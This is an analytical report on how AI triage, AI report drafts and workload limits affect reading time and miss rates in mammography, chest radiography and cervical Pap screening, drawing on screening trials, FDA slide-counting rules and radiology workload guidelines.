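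Hernström and colleagues counted readings but did not measure how long they took. Each remaining reading would have had to take 79% longer to cancel out the 44% reduction, which seems unlikely. Still, the time saved may be less than 44%, because the number of consensus meetings, in which two radiologists discuss a difficult case, did not fall. The trial also doesn't show that a radiologist with AI can safely read each case faster, because it reduced the number of readings without tightening the time limit on the rest.

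*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation using 115,973 stored mammograms from five National Health Service screening services in Britain. In the simulation, replacing the second reader with Google's AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new mammograms differed too much from the stored ones. A department therefore can't assume that an AI will clear the same share of cases locally as it did in a study.

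### Seconds per case in German screening

The largest source of reading times by AI rating is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Its AI system tagged 57% of examinations as normal and selected the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious examinations unsuspicious, an alert prompted a second look. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each chose case by case whether to use the AI software.

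When at least one reader used the AI, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Recalls for further tests were slightly less common, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without. These figures are adjusted because the study was not randomised and the radiologists' choice of software had distorted the comparison. Some radiologists used the AI software for cases tagged as normal, which it could list one after another for faster reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Reordering a worklist can therefore change how people read even if they still read every case.

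Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no tag and 99 seconds on the most suspicious ones. The means were 39 seconds for normal-tagged examinations and 67 seconds for all others. Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings done without the AI, so the study doesn't show whether the AI saved time overall. The normal-tagged examinations were probably also easier to read, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the tag.

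If a department stopped reading the normal-tagged cases, the average time per case would rise from about 50 seconds to 67, because those cases made up 59% of the examinations in the AI group but, going by the means, only 46% of the reading time. If a manager cut reading hours by 59% to match the drop in cases, readers would have 50 seconds for cases that had been taking them 67. That is a 25% cut, and under the m^f rule it would raise a 10% miss rate to 18%. Cervical screening laboratories faced a similar problem when they had to decide how to count computer-assisted slides.

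The alerts added reading time but seem to have been worth it. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, and about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group.

### Leaving cleared cases unread

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that AI tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group came from examinations tagged as normal.

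A Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms estimated that human reading could fall by about 70% if radiologists read only the cases the AI rated as high-risk (reported in Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). This approach would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

Both calculations count only cancers that radiologists found, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed doesn't appear as a loss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newest version of one AI model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in Norway, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. The programme would not have lost those interval cancers by removing cleared cases, since its readers hadn't found them either, but removing the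 cases would take away any chance of a more careful reader finding them.

Chest X-rays are harder to clear because "normal" has to mean free of many diseases at once, and researchers don't agree on which harmless changes count as normal. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which AI cleared only 28–67% of normal X-rays at a setting that flagged more than 99% of abnormal ones.

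Suppose half of 10,000 chest X-rays are normal. An AI that flags 99% of abnormal X-rays would wrongly clear 50 of the 5,000 abnormal ones. At the low end of the range, it would also clear 1,400 normal X-rays, leaving 8,550 for people to read, 58% of them abnormal. At the high end, it would clear 3,350 normal X-rays, leaving 6,600, 75% of them abnormal. The workload would fall by 14% to 34%, much less than in the breast-screening scenarios.

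One product, made by Oxipit, has European approval to report normal chest X-rays on its own. In the UK, the law still requires a person to sign off every report. Nash and colleagues point out that the usual checks also don't cover unread cases, because there is no radiologist's report for a colleague to disagree with. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays.

### Checking drafts and flags

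Radiologists who used an AI platform to draft reports made significantly fewer major diagnostic errors, according to Yesil's *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (December 3, 2026). The claim comes from an announcement that Aidoc, the software's maker, released three days earlier. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which ones had begun as AI drafts (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). They found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with the software and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

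These differences are large, and blinding the reviewers was a strength. But Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and the reviewers counted discrepancies they judged likely to matter clinically, not confirmed major errors. The comparison is also fair only if the two groups of cases were equally difficult. If radiologists used the drafts more often for simple scans, the software would look better than it is.

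The result concerns accuracy, and Yesil notes that AI drafts have not yet been shown to save time in ordinary work. An earlier study at Northwestern University did find a time saving with a different AI model. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that drafts of X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient with no loss of accuracy. The two results together do not show that drafts make radiologists both faster and more accurate.

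Detection and triage tools can slow down radiologists, who have to check which flags are false, according to Curtis Langlotz, whose workforce estimates assumed large savings from delegating cases to AI. This is his opinion, quoted in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), not a measurement. But in one mammography study, average reading time did rise, from 63 seconds without AI to 72 seconds with it.

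*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a systematic review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two thirds of the studies that measured time found a saving. But when the reviewers pooled the studies similar enough to compare, they found no evidence that AI reduced the overall time. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

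Savings on some cases and losses on others could produce this result. Suppose an AI saves ten seconds on each unflagged case and adds 40 seconds to each flagged one. If it flags 20% of cases, the two effects cancel. If it flags 10%, readers save an average of five seconds per case, and if it flags 30%, they lose five. A department should therefore measure how long its own readers take on flagged and unflagged cases before counting on any saving.

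### How triage changes the mix of cases

Suppose a screening programme has 10,000 mammograms, 60 of which show a cancer, and an AI clears 7,000 of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Mammograms | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before triage | 10,000 | 60 | 6 |
| Cleared | 7,000 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Flagged | 3,000 | 54 | 18 |

The flagged pile has three times the original prevalence, and the cleared pile has about a seventh of it. The contrast was sharper in PRAIM, where readers in the AI group found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged normal and 15.7 per 1,000 of the others.

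At PRAIM's average reading times, one reader would need 76 hours to read the cleared cases, or nearly 13 hours for each cancer among them. The flagged cases would take 56 hours, or about one hour per cancer. This difference is the strongest argument for leaving cleared cases unread when readers are scarce.

But skipping the cleared cases also means missing any cancers among them. If readers miss 20% of cancers in both piles, they find 48 of the 60 when they read everything and 43 when they read only the flagged pile. To find 48 from the flagged pile alone, they would have to detect 89% of its cancers instead of 80%. Under the m^f rule, that would take about 37% more search time per case, and probably more in practice. The AI's marks might provide some of the improvement instead. Either way, a department that removes the cleared cases and also spends less time on each flagged one is likely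 to find fewer cancers than before.

### Why readers miss more when targets are rare

The miss rate may differ between the two piles. In laboratory searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues found this low-prevalence effect in mammography. Radiologists missed more cancers when the researchers slipped test cases into their ordinary screening work than when half their cases were cancers.

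Two changes can produce the effect. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. Stopping sooner can be a reasonable use of time. With the values in the earlier stopping example, the best search time would be 3.6 minutes per case before triage. After triage, it would be 5.8 minutes per case in the flagged pile and zero in the cleared pile. The number of cases to read would fall by 70%, but total search time would fall by only about half.

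Because of the low-prevalence effect, readers should miss a larger share of cancers and raise fewer false alarms in the cleared pile, and do the reverse in the flagged pile. Suppose the miss rate rises from 20% to 40% among cleared cases and falls from 20% to 15% among flagged ones. Readers would miss 2.4 cancers in the cleared pile instead of 1.2, but 8.1 in the flagged pile instead of 10.8. The programme would miss fewer cancers overall, 10.5 instead of 12, because nearly all the cancers are in the flagged pile.

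The MASAI researchers let radiologists see the AI's scores, hoping that they would raise fewer false alarms among low-risk cases and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones. The trial's good results are consistent with that, but they can't show how much the scores contributed, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) gives an idea of how large the effect might be. Three radiologists reread 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The original readers had detected 61% of these cancers and recalled 2% of the healthy women. The new readers detected 81% but would have recalled 33% of the healthy women.

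Prevalence is probably not the only cause. The new readers were different people, they had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and their decisions had no consequences for patients. A prevalence of 50% is also far above anything that triage produces in screening. In the worked example, more than 98% of the flagged cases are healthy, so the effect of prevalence on readers should be much weaker.

In PRAIM, readers using the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal. Readers not using it found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, nearly twice the rate. The "normal" tag may have led readers to overlook some cancers. But the difference could be due to chance, and radiologists may have moved suspicious-looking cases into their usual software, which would have counted them in the other group. Readers using the AI also recalled slightly more of the women with normal-tagged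 examinations, which would be surprising if they had stopped looking carefully.

### Relying on the AI when time is short

Readers can cope with a tight time budget by following the AI's advice. Whether this does harm depends on how good the AI is and what they would have found without it.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment in which 45 beginners looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had five seconds per bag and others had ten. They uncovered each image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much of it had been searched. In half of the trials, an automated aid told them whether the bag contained a weapon. It was right 85% of the time. In each block of 60 bags, it missed one of the 30 weapons and gave a false alarm for eight of the 30 harmless bags.

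People with only five seconds detected weapons less well and searched less of the harmless bags. The aid did not help them and made performance slightly worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its limited reliability. They also cite earlier experiments in which people under extreme time pressure relied more on automated advice. That can improve results if the aid is more accurate than the person.

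*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people matching faces also rely more on an automated aid when they are short of time. It describes an earlier study in which people were right about 60% of the time when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time when they had two seconds or no time limit. Greater reliance is not always harmful, because someone who is right only 60% of the time would do better to follow an aid that is right 85% of the time.

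AI can also change radiologists' decisions when nobody hurries them. Six weeks after their first reading, the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study read the same mammograms again with AI. Their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13, and the share of healthy women they would have recalled fell from 33% to 14%. But their detection rate also fell, from 81% to 75%. In their individual readings, they changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal after seeing the AI's result, and 57 of those women had cancer. They changed only six from normal to suspicious.

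In screening, accepting a "normal" label too readily is probably a bigger danger than accepting a flag too readily. Readers can't simply follow the flags, since in the worked example that would mean recalling 3,000 women to find 54 cancers. Radiologists in MASAI were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1.2% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. A "normal" label is much easier to accept because it is nearly always right and agreeing with it ends the case. If a department gives readers only a few seconds for each case the AI has cleared, they may add little to the AI's result.

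None of these experiments tested radiologists who had AI and a tight time limit over a full shift. Such readers would probably rely on the AI more, but the size of the effect in a reading room is unknown.

### Lists made up only of hard cases

Researchers have measured how AI ratings relate to reading time and how prevalence affects decisions, but so far they have only argued that a list of hard cases tires readers more. Nash and colleagues warn that removing normal chest X-rays could increase fatigue and errors, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal image may lose confidence in calling one normal. Parikh and Lexa suggest that reading only complex scans all day may cause stress.

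Both concerns are plausible, but neither has been tested in the available studies. Parikh and Lexa describe a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists in which burnout was slightly more common among those who used AI (40.9% compared with 38.6%). In another Chinese survey, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Neither survey compared mixed lists with hard ones. To test the concerns directly, researchers would give the same readers both kinds of list, with the same total reading time, and measure their detection rate on matched cases at the end of each.

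Until someone runs that test, a department could mix some cleared cases back into the worklist, as Nash and colleagues suggest. In the worked example, adding 500 cleared mammograms to the 3,000 flagged ones would increase reading time by about 10%. That might help readers remember what normal looks like, but it would be a weak check on the AI, because 500 cleared mammograms would contain fewer than 0.5 cancers on average.

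## How cervical screening counted computer-assisted slides

American cytology laboratories already had a legal workload limit when computer assistance arrived, so their regulator had to decide how much a computer-assisted Pap test should count toward it. In a Pap test, screeners search a slide of cervical cells for cancer and for changes that could lead to it.

In November 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported on women harmed by laboratories that had missed abnormalities on their slides. Screeners in some of those laboratories read about 200 slides a day or more, according to Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*. In response, Congress passed a law the next year, and the regulations under it allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours. This limit is not a target, and each laboratory must also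 set an individual limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

The limit of 100 slides in eight hours works out at 4.8 minutes per slide, including any breaks. Someone who screens for only four hours may read 50. Birdsong acknowledges that no robust data supported the limit, and Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, attributes it to expert consensus.

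In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), a laboratory inspector said that laboratories set the personal limit for 95–99% of screeners at the maximum of 100 slides. The inspector had never seen a laboratory discover on its own that a screener had exceeded the limit. Laboratories checked that nobody had screened more than 100 slides, but often did not check the number against the hours worked.

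### How the limit doubled

In 2003, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System. The system scans each slide and picks 22 fields of view, the small areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in these fields, they report the slide as negative without searching the rest. If anything looks abnormal, they must review the whole slide. In 2008, the FDA approved a second system, FocalPoint, which picks ten fields.

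In the search-time model, a smaller area takes less time to search, so a higher limit made sense. The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. It based both limits on the manufacturers' trials, in which most screeners worked on the study for only part of a day and their hourly rates were scaled up to eight hours. The first three columns below come from Elsheikh, in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, and the last is calculated from them.

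| | Hours screened per day | Slides per day, scaled to 8 hours | Slides read per day (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep, fastest screener | 4.2 | 230 | 121 |
| ThinPrep, slowest laboratory | 7.8 | 109 | 106 |
| FocalPoint, fastest screener | 4.8 | 172 | 104 |

All three rows work out to a little over 100 slides in an actual working day. The highest rates came from screeners who stopped after four or five hours, and nobody in either trial read 200 slides in a day. Some of the fast screeners might have kept up their pace for eight hours, but neither trial tested this.

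The trials also left out the time screeners spend checking a patient's history and entering results. At 200 slides in eight hours, each slide gets 144 seconds. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide takes 48 seconds and computer work takes 43, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. At 100 slides in eight hours, the same calculation leaves 197 seconds, or 8.9 per field. Doubling the number of slides therefore cuts viewing time per slide by 73%.

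### What happened above 100 slides a day

Two small studies tested the higher workloads directly. Each asked three screeners to work at their usual pace, then as fast as they could without lowering quality, and finally 15% faster than that. Elsheikh and colleagues did this with ThinPrep over eight weeks, and Levi and colleagues with FocalPoint over six. Elsheikh reports these results for the FocalPoint screeners:

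| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 38% | 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 15.5% | 10.5% |

The ThinPrep screeners' average workload rose from about 87 to 118 slides a day, and the share of slides they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Elsheikh (2015) reports that screeners in both studies also missed a significantly larger share of abnormal slides.

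Both studies compared the same people at different speeds, but six people is a small sample. Everyone also did the fastest phase last, so a change in the slides over those weeks could have affected the results.

Lost search time probably explains only part of the fall in abnormal calls. Under the m^f rule, the FocalPoint screeners' cut in time would raise a 10% miss rate to 21% and so reduce the abnormalities found by about 12%, but abnormal calls fell by 32%. Screeners also seem to have wanted stronger evidence before calling a slide abnormal. Elsheikh's review of other studies supports this, since most missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields the computer had picked.

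Some of the lost calls may have been false alarms. In the ThinPrep study, borderline results fell from 6.7% of slides to 4.9%, while the share of them that tested positive for HPV, the virus behind nearly all cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Elsheikh takes this as a sign that screeners were missing real abnormalities. But if those shares apply to all the borderline slides, HPV-positive borderline results fell only from 3.2% to 2.9% of slides, while HPV-negative ones fell from 3.5% to 2.0%, so most of the borderline results that disappeared were HPV-negative and less worrying. The miss rate also rose, however, so this does not make the fast pace safe.

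Renshaw and Elsheikh looked for a workload threshold by comparing published studies of ThinPrep with manual screening. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the system consistently helped screeners find more high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer. Above 103, that benefit disappeared. The 103 figure is probably imprecise because the studies came from different laboratories with different screeners and patients.

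The British MAVARIC trial, which Kitchener and colleagues published in 2011, was much larger and randomised. Computer-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or severe precancers, but productivity rose by 60–80%. If manual screeners found 80 of 100 such precancers, assisted screeners would find about 74. A screener who reads 70% more slides would still find more precancers per day, which matters if slides would otherwise go unread. A programme that already reads every slide would save labour by using computer assistance but find fewer precancers.

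### Half a slide, one slide, or one and a half

The 200-slide limit was also hard to apply. If a screener looked at the 22 fields and then reviewed the whole slide, laboratories could count that as half a slide or as one, and inspectors also disagreed about the count. In July 2010, the FDA settled how to count these slides for both systems.

| Type of review | Counts as | Minutes allowed |
|---|---|---|
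| Fields of view only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 |
| Full review only | 1 slide | 4.8 |
| Fields, then full review | 1.5 slides | 7.2 |

The total slide count may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. The FDA warned that this is only an upper limit and that laboratories should never use it as an expectation for daily productivity.

Suppose 30% of slides need both kinds of review. Every 100 slides then include 70 that count as half a slide and 30 that count as one and a half, which makes 35 + 45 = 80. The screener may read 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 slides a day, not 200. If every slide starts with a field review and a share p then needs a full one, the limit is

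slides per day = 100 ÷ (0.5 + p)

The limit is 200 slides when none get a full review, 153 when 15% do, and 100 when 50% do, which is the same as the limit for manual screening.

Some laboratory staff thought a count of one and a half slides was too high, because a screener who has seen the fields already has an impression of the slide. But a lower count would give screeners less time for the slides on which they had seen something suspicious.

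A timing study of 102 screeners gives some support to the figure of 4.8 minutes for a full review. Gutierrez, who worked at the FDA, described the study and said that calculations from the median time came close to 100 slides a day. Half of the reviews take longer than the median, and Gutierrez noted that using the 75th percentile instead could require a change to the limit.

Gutierrez also proposed giving each screener personal weights, which the imaging system would update from their performance over the previous two to four weeks. This would suit people who work at different speeds, but if the weights depended on speed alone, a screener who began to rush would soon have a higher limit.

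The counting rule has a similar weakness, because a screener who does fewer full reviews can read more slides within the limit. At their usual pace, the FocalPoint screeners read 76.7 slides, which would count as about 67. At their fastest, they read 114.1, which would count as 79 because they fully reviewed half as large a share. Their count would rise by only 17%, although they read 49% more slides. Abnormal calls fell by a third at the faster pace, but the workload was still well within the legal limit.

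### The professional societies' lower figure

The American Society of Cytopathology published stricter recommendations in 2011, and other major professional societies endorsed them. The Society recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method, and that nobody screen Pap tests for more than seven hours a day. It also recommended that an eight-hour shift include a 30-minute lunch and two 15-minute breaks away from all microscope and computer work.

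If 20% of slides get a full review, the recommended 70 counted slides correspond to 100 actual slides, which is roughly the workload above which the studies found more misses. Screening 70 counted slides in seven hours allows 6 minutes for each, compared with the FDA's 4.8 minutes. The recommended number is an average for the laboratory, so a fast and accurate screener may exceed it.

The society also recommended full review of at least 15% of slides or twice the share that the laboratory calls abnormal, whichever is greater. This closes part of the gap in the FDA's rule, because screeners could no longer fit in more slides by skipping nearly all full reviews.

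The recommendations rested on the two studies of faster screening, the comparison of published workloads, evidence that fatigue grows during the day, and the weakness of the manufacturers' extrapolations. These sources are less independent than they look, because Elsheikh chaired the group that wrote the recommendations, led one of the two studies and co-wrote the other. Renshaw was also in the group. The evidence still supports a figure well below 200, but it can't show that 70 is better than 60 or 80.

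Most laboratories would not have had to change much. In a survey of 31 laboratories that Elsheikh cites, every hospital laboratory averaged 100 or fewer actual slides per screener per day, and 88% of the others averaged 120 or fewer. Large commercial laboratories, where the pressure to work fast may be greatest, hardly took part.

### New York's proposal to raise its limit

New York has been stricter than the federal government. The New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Cytopathology Standards* (2016) includes a limit of 80 Pap slides a day, with slides counted as 0.5, 1 or 1.5 as in the federal rules. Laboratories had to reassess screeners at least every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device. One commenter asked for a flat limit of 100, and the department replied that this would conflict with state law.

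The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the public health law* (2024) has since removed the limit of 80, and the statute now requires only that state standards be at least as strict as federal ones (New York State Senate's *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears*, 2024). The Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory, dates the amendment to December 13, 2024.

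In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health proposed raising the slide limit from 80 to 100 (*Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). It would keep the reassessment every three months but drop a provision that lets laboratory directors approve up to 96 slides for experienced and accurate screeners, since everyone could then read up to 100. The department invited comments until September 4, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards*.

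New York counts only the hours a screener spends examining slides, not breaks or other duties. Someone who examines slides for six hours may read 60 now and could read 75 under the proposal. The minimum average time per counted slide would fall from 6 minutes, which matches the society's recommendation, to 4.8 minutes. A screener working at the limit would have 20% less time for each counted slide, and the m^f rule predicts that a 10% miss rate would rise to 16%. The actual effect would depend on how many screeners work near the limit and whether laboratories lower the limit for screeners who begin to miss more.

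### The same half-slide for a newer AI system

The FDA authorised a newer AI system, Genius, in January 2024. It scans the whole slide and shows the screener a gallery of the cells and clusters it rates as most relevant. The gallery has 30 main images, according to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* (2024), a copy of the FDA's decision summary. The screener must look at all 30 and can view the rest of the slide on screen. If still unsure, they examine the glass slide under a microscope.

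The counting rule is almost unchanged. Hologic's instructions, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), count an AI review as 0.5 slide, a full review of the glass slide as 1, and both as 1.5. A screener who never needs the glass slide may therefore read 200 cases a day, at 2.4 minutes each.

In a trial with 1,994 slides at four laboratories, screeners detected 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers with the AI and 74.0% with manual review, although false alarms rose from 2.8% to 5.2%. Results differed greatly between laboratories, so a laboratory can't assume that its own screeners will benefit. The detection rate rose from 54% to 84% at one laboratory and fell from 87% to 78% at another.

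The evidence for 200 cases a day is weaker. The 12 screeners' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and Hologic found almost no relation between a screener's median time and their detection rate. But this compares different people, as in the earlier example of Anna and Ben. The trial also didn't resemble a full day of ordinary screening, because the screeners worked on it only part-time and 31–39% of the slides were abnormal, far more than usual.

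Medians also don't show how long the slowest cases take. One screener's median was 104 seconds, but 5% of their cases took more than 644 seconds. A laboratory that scheduled work by medians would leave too little time for these cases.

Hologic instructs laboratories to set individual limits according to performance. Its marketing page, *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System*, presents the half-slide count as a way to increase "workload potential". A manager who sees the count that way could easily treat the maximum as a target, which the FDA warned against.

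### What carries over to radiology

Radiology departments could similarly weight cases by the kind of reading they need. Based on average reading times in the German breast-screening study, an examination that the AI tagged as normal would count as about 0.6 of any other examination. A department should base these weights on its own readers' times over full shifts, including time spent on reports and other computer work. The manufacturers' cytology trials did not time full shifts or include this additional work.

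Hurried screeners saved time partly by doing fewer full reviews, the more careful step. Hurried radiologists might likewise open fewer earlier scans for comparison. A department could check for this by tracking how often radiologists open earlier scans, both before and after it changes the time budget.

The 100-slide limit does not apply well to radiology, because radiology cases vary too much for the single number that makes some sense for Pap slides. Even cytologists objected when federal officials decided in 2017 that quick checks of whether a needle sample contained enough cells should count towards the limit. Newitt reports the argument that these checks are a different kind of work from finding a few abnormal cells among many normal ones. Pap screening also has more protection against individual errors than most radiology, since a pathologist confirms abnormal slides and laboratories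 re-examine at least 10% of those that screeners call negative.

The biggest difference from AI triage that clears whole cases is that the imaging systems remove most of the area of each slide, so the average slide takes less time and a higher limit can be reasonable. Triage leaves the slower cases, so the average time per case rises. If a laboratory could remove every slide that needed only a field review, its screeners would be left with slides that each count as one and a half, and their limit would fall to 66 a day. A radiology department that stops reading cleared cases should likewise expect to lower its cap on cases per shift.

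## Choosing between fixed limits and professional judgment

Federal rules limit how many Pap slides a person can screen in a day, but no American law sets a similar limit for radiology cases. A department can set its own limit or let its radiologists decide how fast to work.

| Approach | What it prevents | How people can get around it | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time floor per case | Signing off after a glance | Leaving a case open without searching it | Less time for hard cases |
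| Cap per hour or shift | Hurrying through a long list | Choosing the easy cases | Scans wait unread |
| Limit on hours | Reading while exhausted | Finishing at home, or taking a second job | The same list in less time |
| Pace left to the reader | Wasting time on easy cases | No rule to get around | Readers speed up when work piles up |

Suppose a reader has 320 minutes for 40 easy X-rays that take three minutes each and 20 hard ones that take ten. If the department requires at least four minutes per X-ray, the easy ones take 160 minutes instead of 120, which leaves eight minutes for each hard one. Under the m^f rule, a 10% miss rate on the hard X-rays would rise to 16%.

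A floor might also prevent few of the misses that already occur. In the neuroradiology comparison that Diagnostic Imaging described, examinations with errors took longer on average than those without, so a floor would probably not have affected most of the examinations with errors. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Workforce Census 2024* includes a warning that micro-managing radiologists' time creates perverse incentives.

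A cap on cases lets readers move time from easy cases to hard ones. But an easy case counts toward the cap as much as a hard one, so readers have a reason to pick the easy cases and leave the hard ones to colleagues. Weighting cases by difficulty reduces this problem. An hourly cap stops readers from rushing through the day's list in the morning, but it also stops them from catching up after a slow case.

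A limit on hours can make readers rush. If a hospital shortens a 12-hour shift to ten hours and keeps the same list, readers have 17% less time per case, and the m^f rule predicts that a 10% miss rate would rise to 15%. The shorter shift would reduce misses overall only if it prevented more misses from tiredness than the faster reading added.

Leaving the pace to readers works only if they can slow down when they need to. In a survey of 432 neuroradiologists described on the AJNR Blog, 79.5% said they at least sometimes read faster than was comfortable for their best work, and 93% had workdays that ran at least an hour over. Overworked radiologists may have been more likely to respond, but the answers suggest that many readers do not really choose their own pace.

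### Current guidelines

Some of the guidance American researchers cite is out of date. Ivanovic and colleagues, who recommended 19–26 examinations per shift, cite a 2012 British guideline of up to six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022) replaced that guideline and was due for review in 2026.

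The newer guidance gives the number of reports a department can expect from a four-hour session, averaged over at least six months. It counts CT and MRI scans by the number of body parts they cover. The College based most of the figures on records from 187 radiologists in the East Midlands of England. The last two columns of the table show these radiologists' average times from opening a report to signing it off, first in office hours and then for extra work paid per report.

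| Examination | Reports in four hours | Minutes allowed | Recorded minutes, office hours | Recorded minutes, paid per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, one body part | 16 | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| CT, two body parts | 10 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| CT, three body parts | 8 | 30 | 17 | 11 |
| MRI, one body part | 14 | 17 | 14 | 8 |
| Plain X-ray | 80 | 3 | – | – |

The College meant to add time for looking at images before starting the report and for loading the next case, but its allowances add 13 minutes to the office-hours average for a CT scan of three body parts and nothing for a CT scan of one. The writing group used its judgment to set the plain X-ray figure after looking at data from London.

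These numbers describe what large departments achieve and are not safety limits. The Royal College of Radiologists says nobody should use them as a minimum or maximum, to manage individuals, or in legal cases. A hospital can use them to estimate how many radiologists to hire, but they don't measure how many findings radiologists miss at that pace.

Radiologists spent less than half as long on a CT scan of one body part when they were paid per report (see the fee-per-report column). Fewer interruptions probably explain some of the difference, and faster readers may have been more likely to volunteer for this extra work. But the work included cancer follow-ups, which usually take longer. The College did not report error rates, so it is unclear whether the radiologists searched less carefully or just wasted less time.

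Ivanovic and colleagues reported in 2024 that the American College of Radiology had issued no workload guideline aimed at reducing errors. They also reported that Japan's national radiology college recommended up to four examinations an hour in 2022. At four an hour, a reader with 320 net minutes would complete 21 examinations, which is within the range Ivanovic and colleagues recommend. The British allowance for a CT scan of one body part also gives 21. This agreement only weakly supports the range, because the British figure is based on ordinary working speeds, not error rates.

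American specialists tend to suggest higher numbers. In *Expected Trainee Interpretive Volumes and Potential Threats to Neuroradiology Program Viability*, a 2025 survey, directors of neuroradiology training programmes considered 32–38.5 cases a day reasonable for senior staff working with trainees. Murphy, in *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*, reported that Ivanovic's department might set a daily cap of 40 examinations once it was fully staffed, which is more than 50% above the upper end of the range Ivanovic's team later recommended.

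### The case for setting limits now

Frank Lexa, a radiologist with a leadership role at the American College of Radiology, has called for a national ten-hour limit on shifts and an hourly cap that depends on the types of examination, according to Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits*. The limits would protect radiologists' health as well as patients. Lexa expects objections over pay, staffing and training.

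The evidence supports capping radiologists' workload more strongly than it supports any particular number. Error rates per case were higher on busier shifts in Ivanovic's department, and radiologists missed more findings when researchers made them read at double speed. But the Royal College of Radiologists cites a 2018 study that found more discrepancies in sessions with fewer than 24 reports. Those sessions may have included harder scans, which is a reason to adjust any cap for the type of case.

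National limits, unlike local ones, would apply equally to competing hospitals. Under local limits, a hospital that slows its readers has to pay for more of them, while a competitor that doesn't can offer quicker reports at a lower price. If the competitor's extra misses come to light years later or not at all, the slower hospital gets little credit for avoiding them. However, a mistake in a national limit would affect every hospital.

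### The case against

In 2019, Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin reviewed research on reading speed and accuracy and found that much of it involved few radiologists and few scans. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, they concluded that reading speed does not influence accuracy.

That conclusion goes too far. Small studies can't establish either that speed has no effect or that a particular speed is safe. Muroff and Berlin also cite the fact that both fast and slow radiologists can be accurate, but, as with Anna and Ben, comparing different people can't show what happens when a manager adds ten cases to someone's list.

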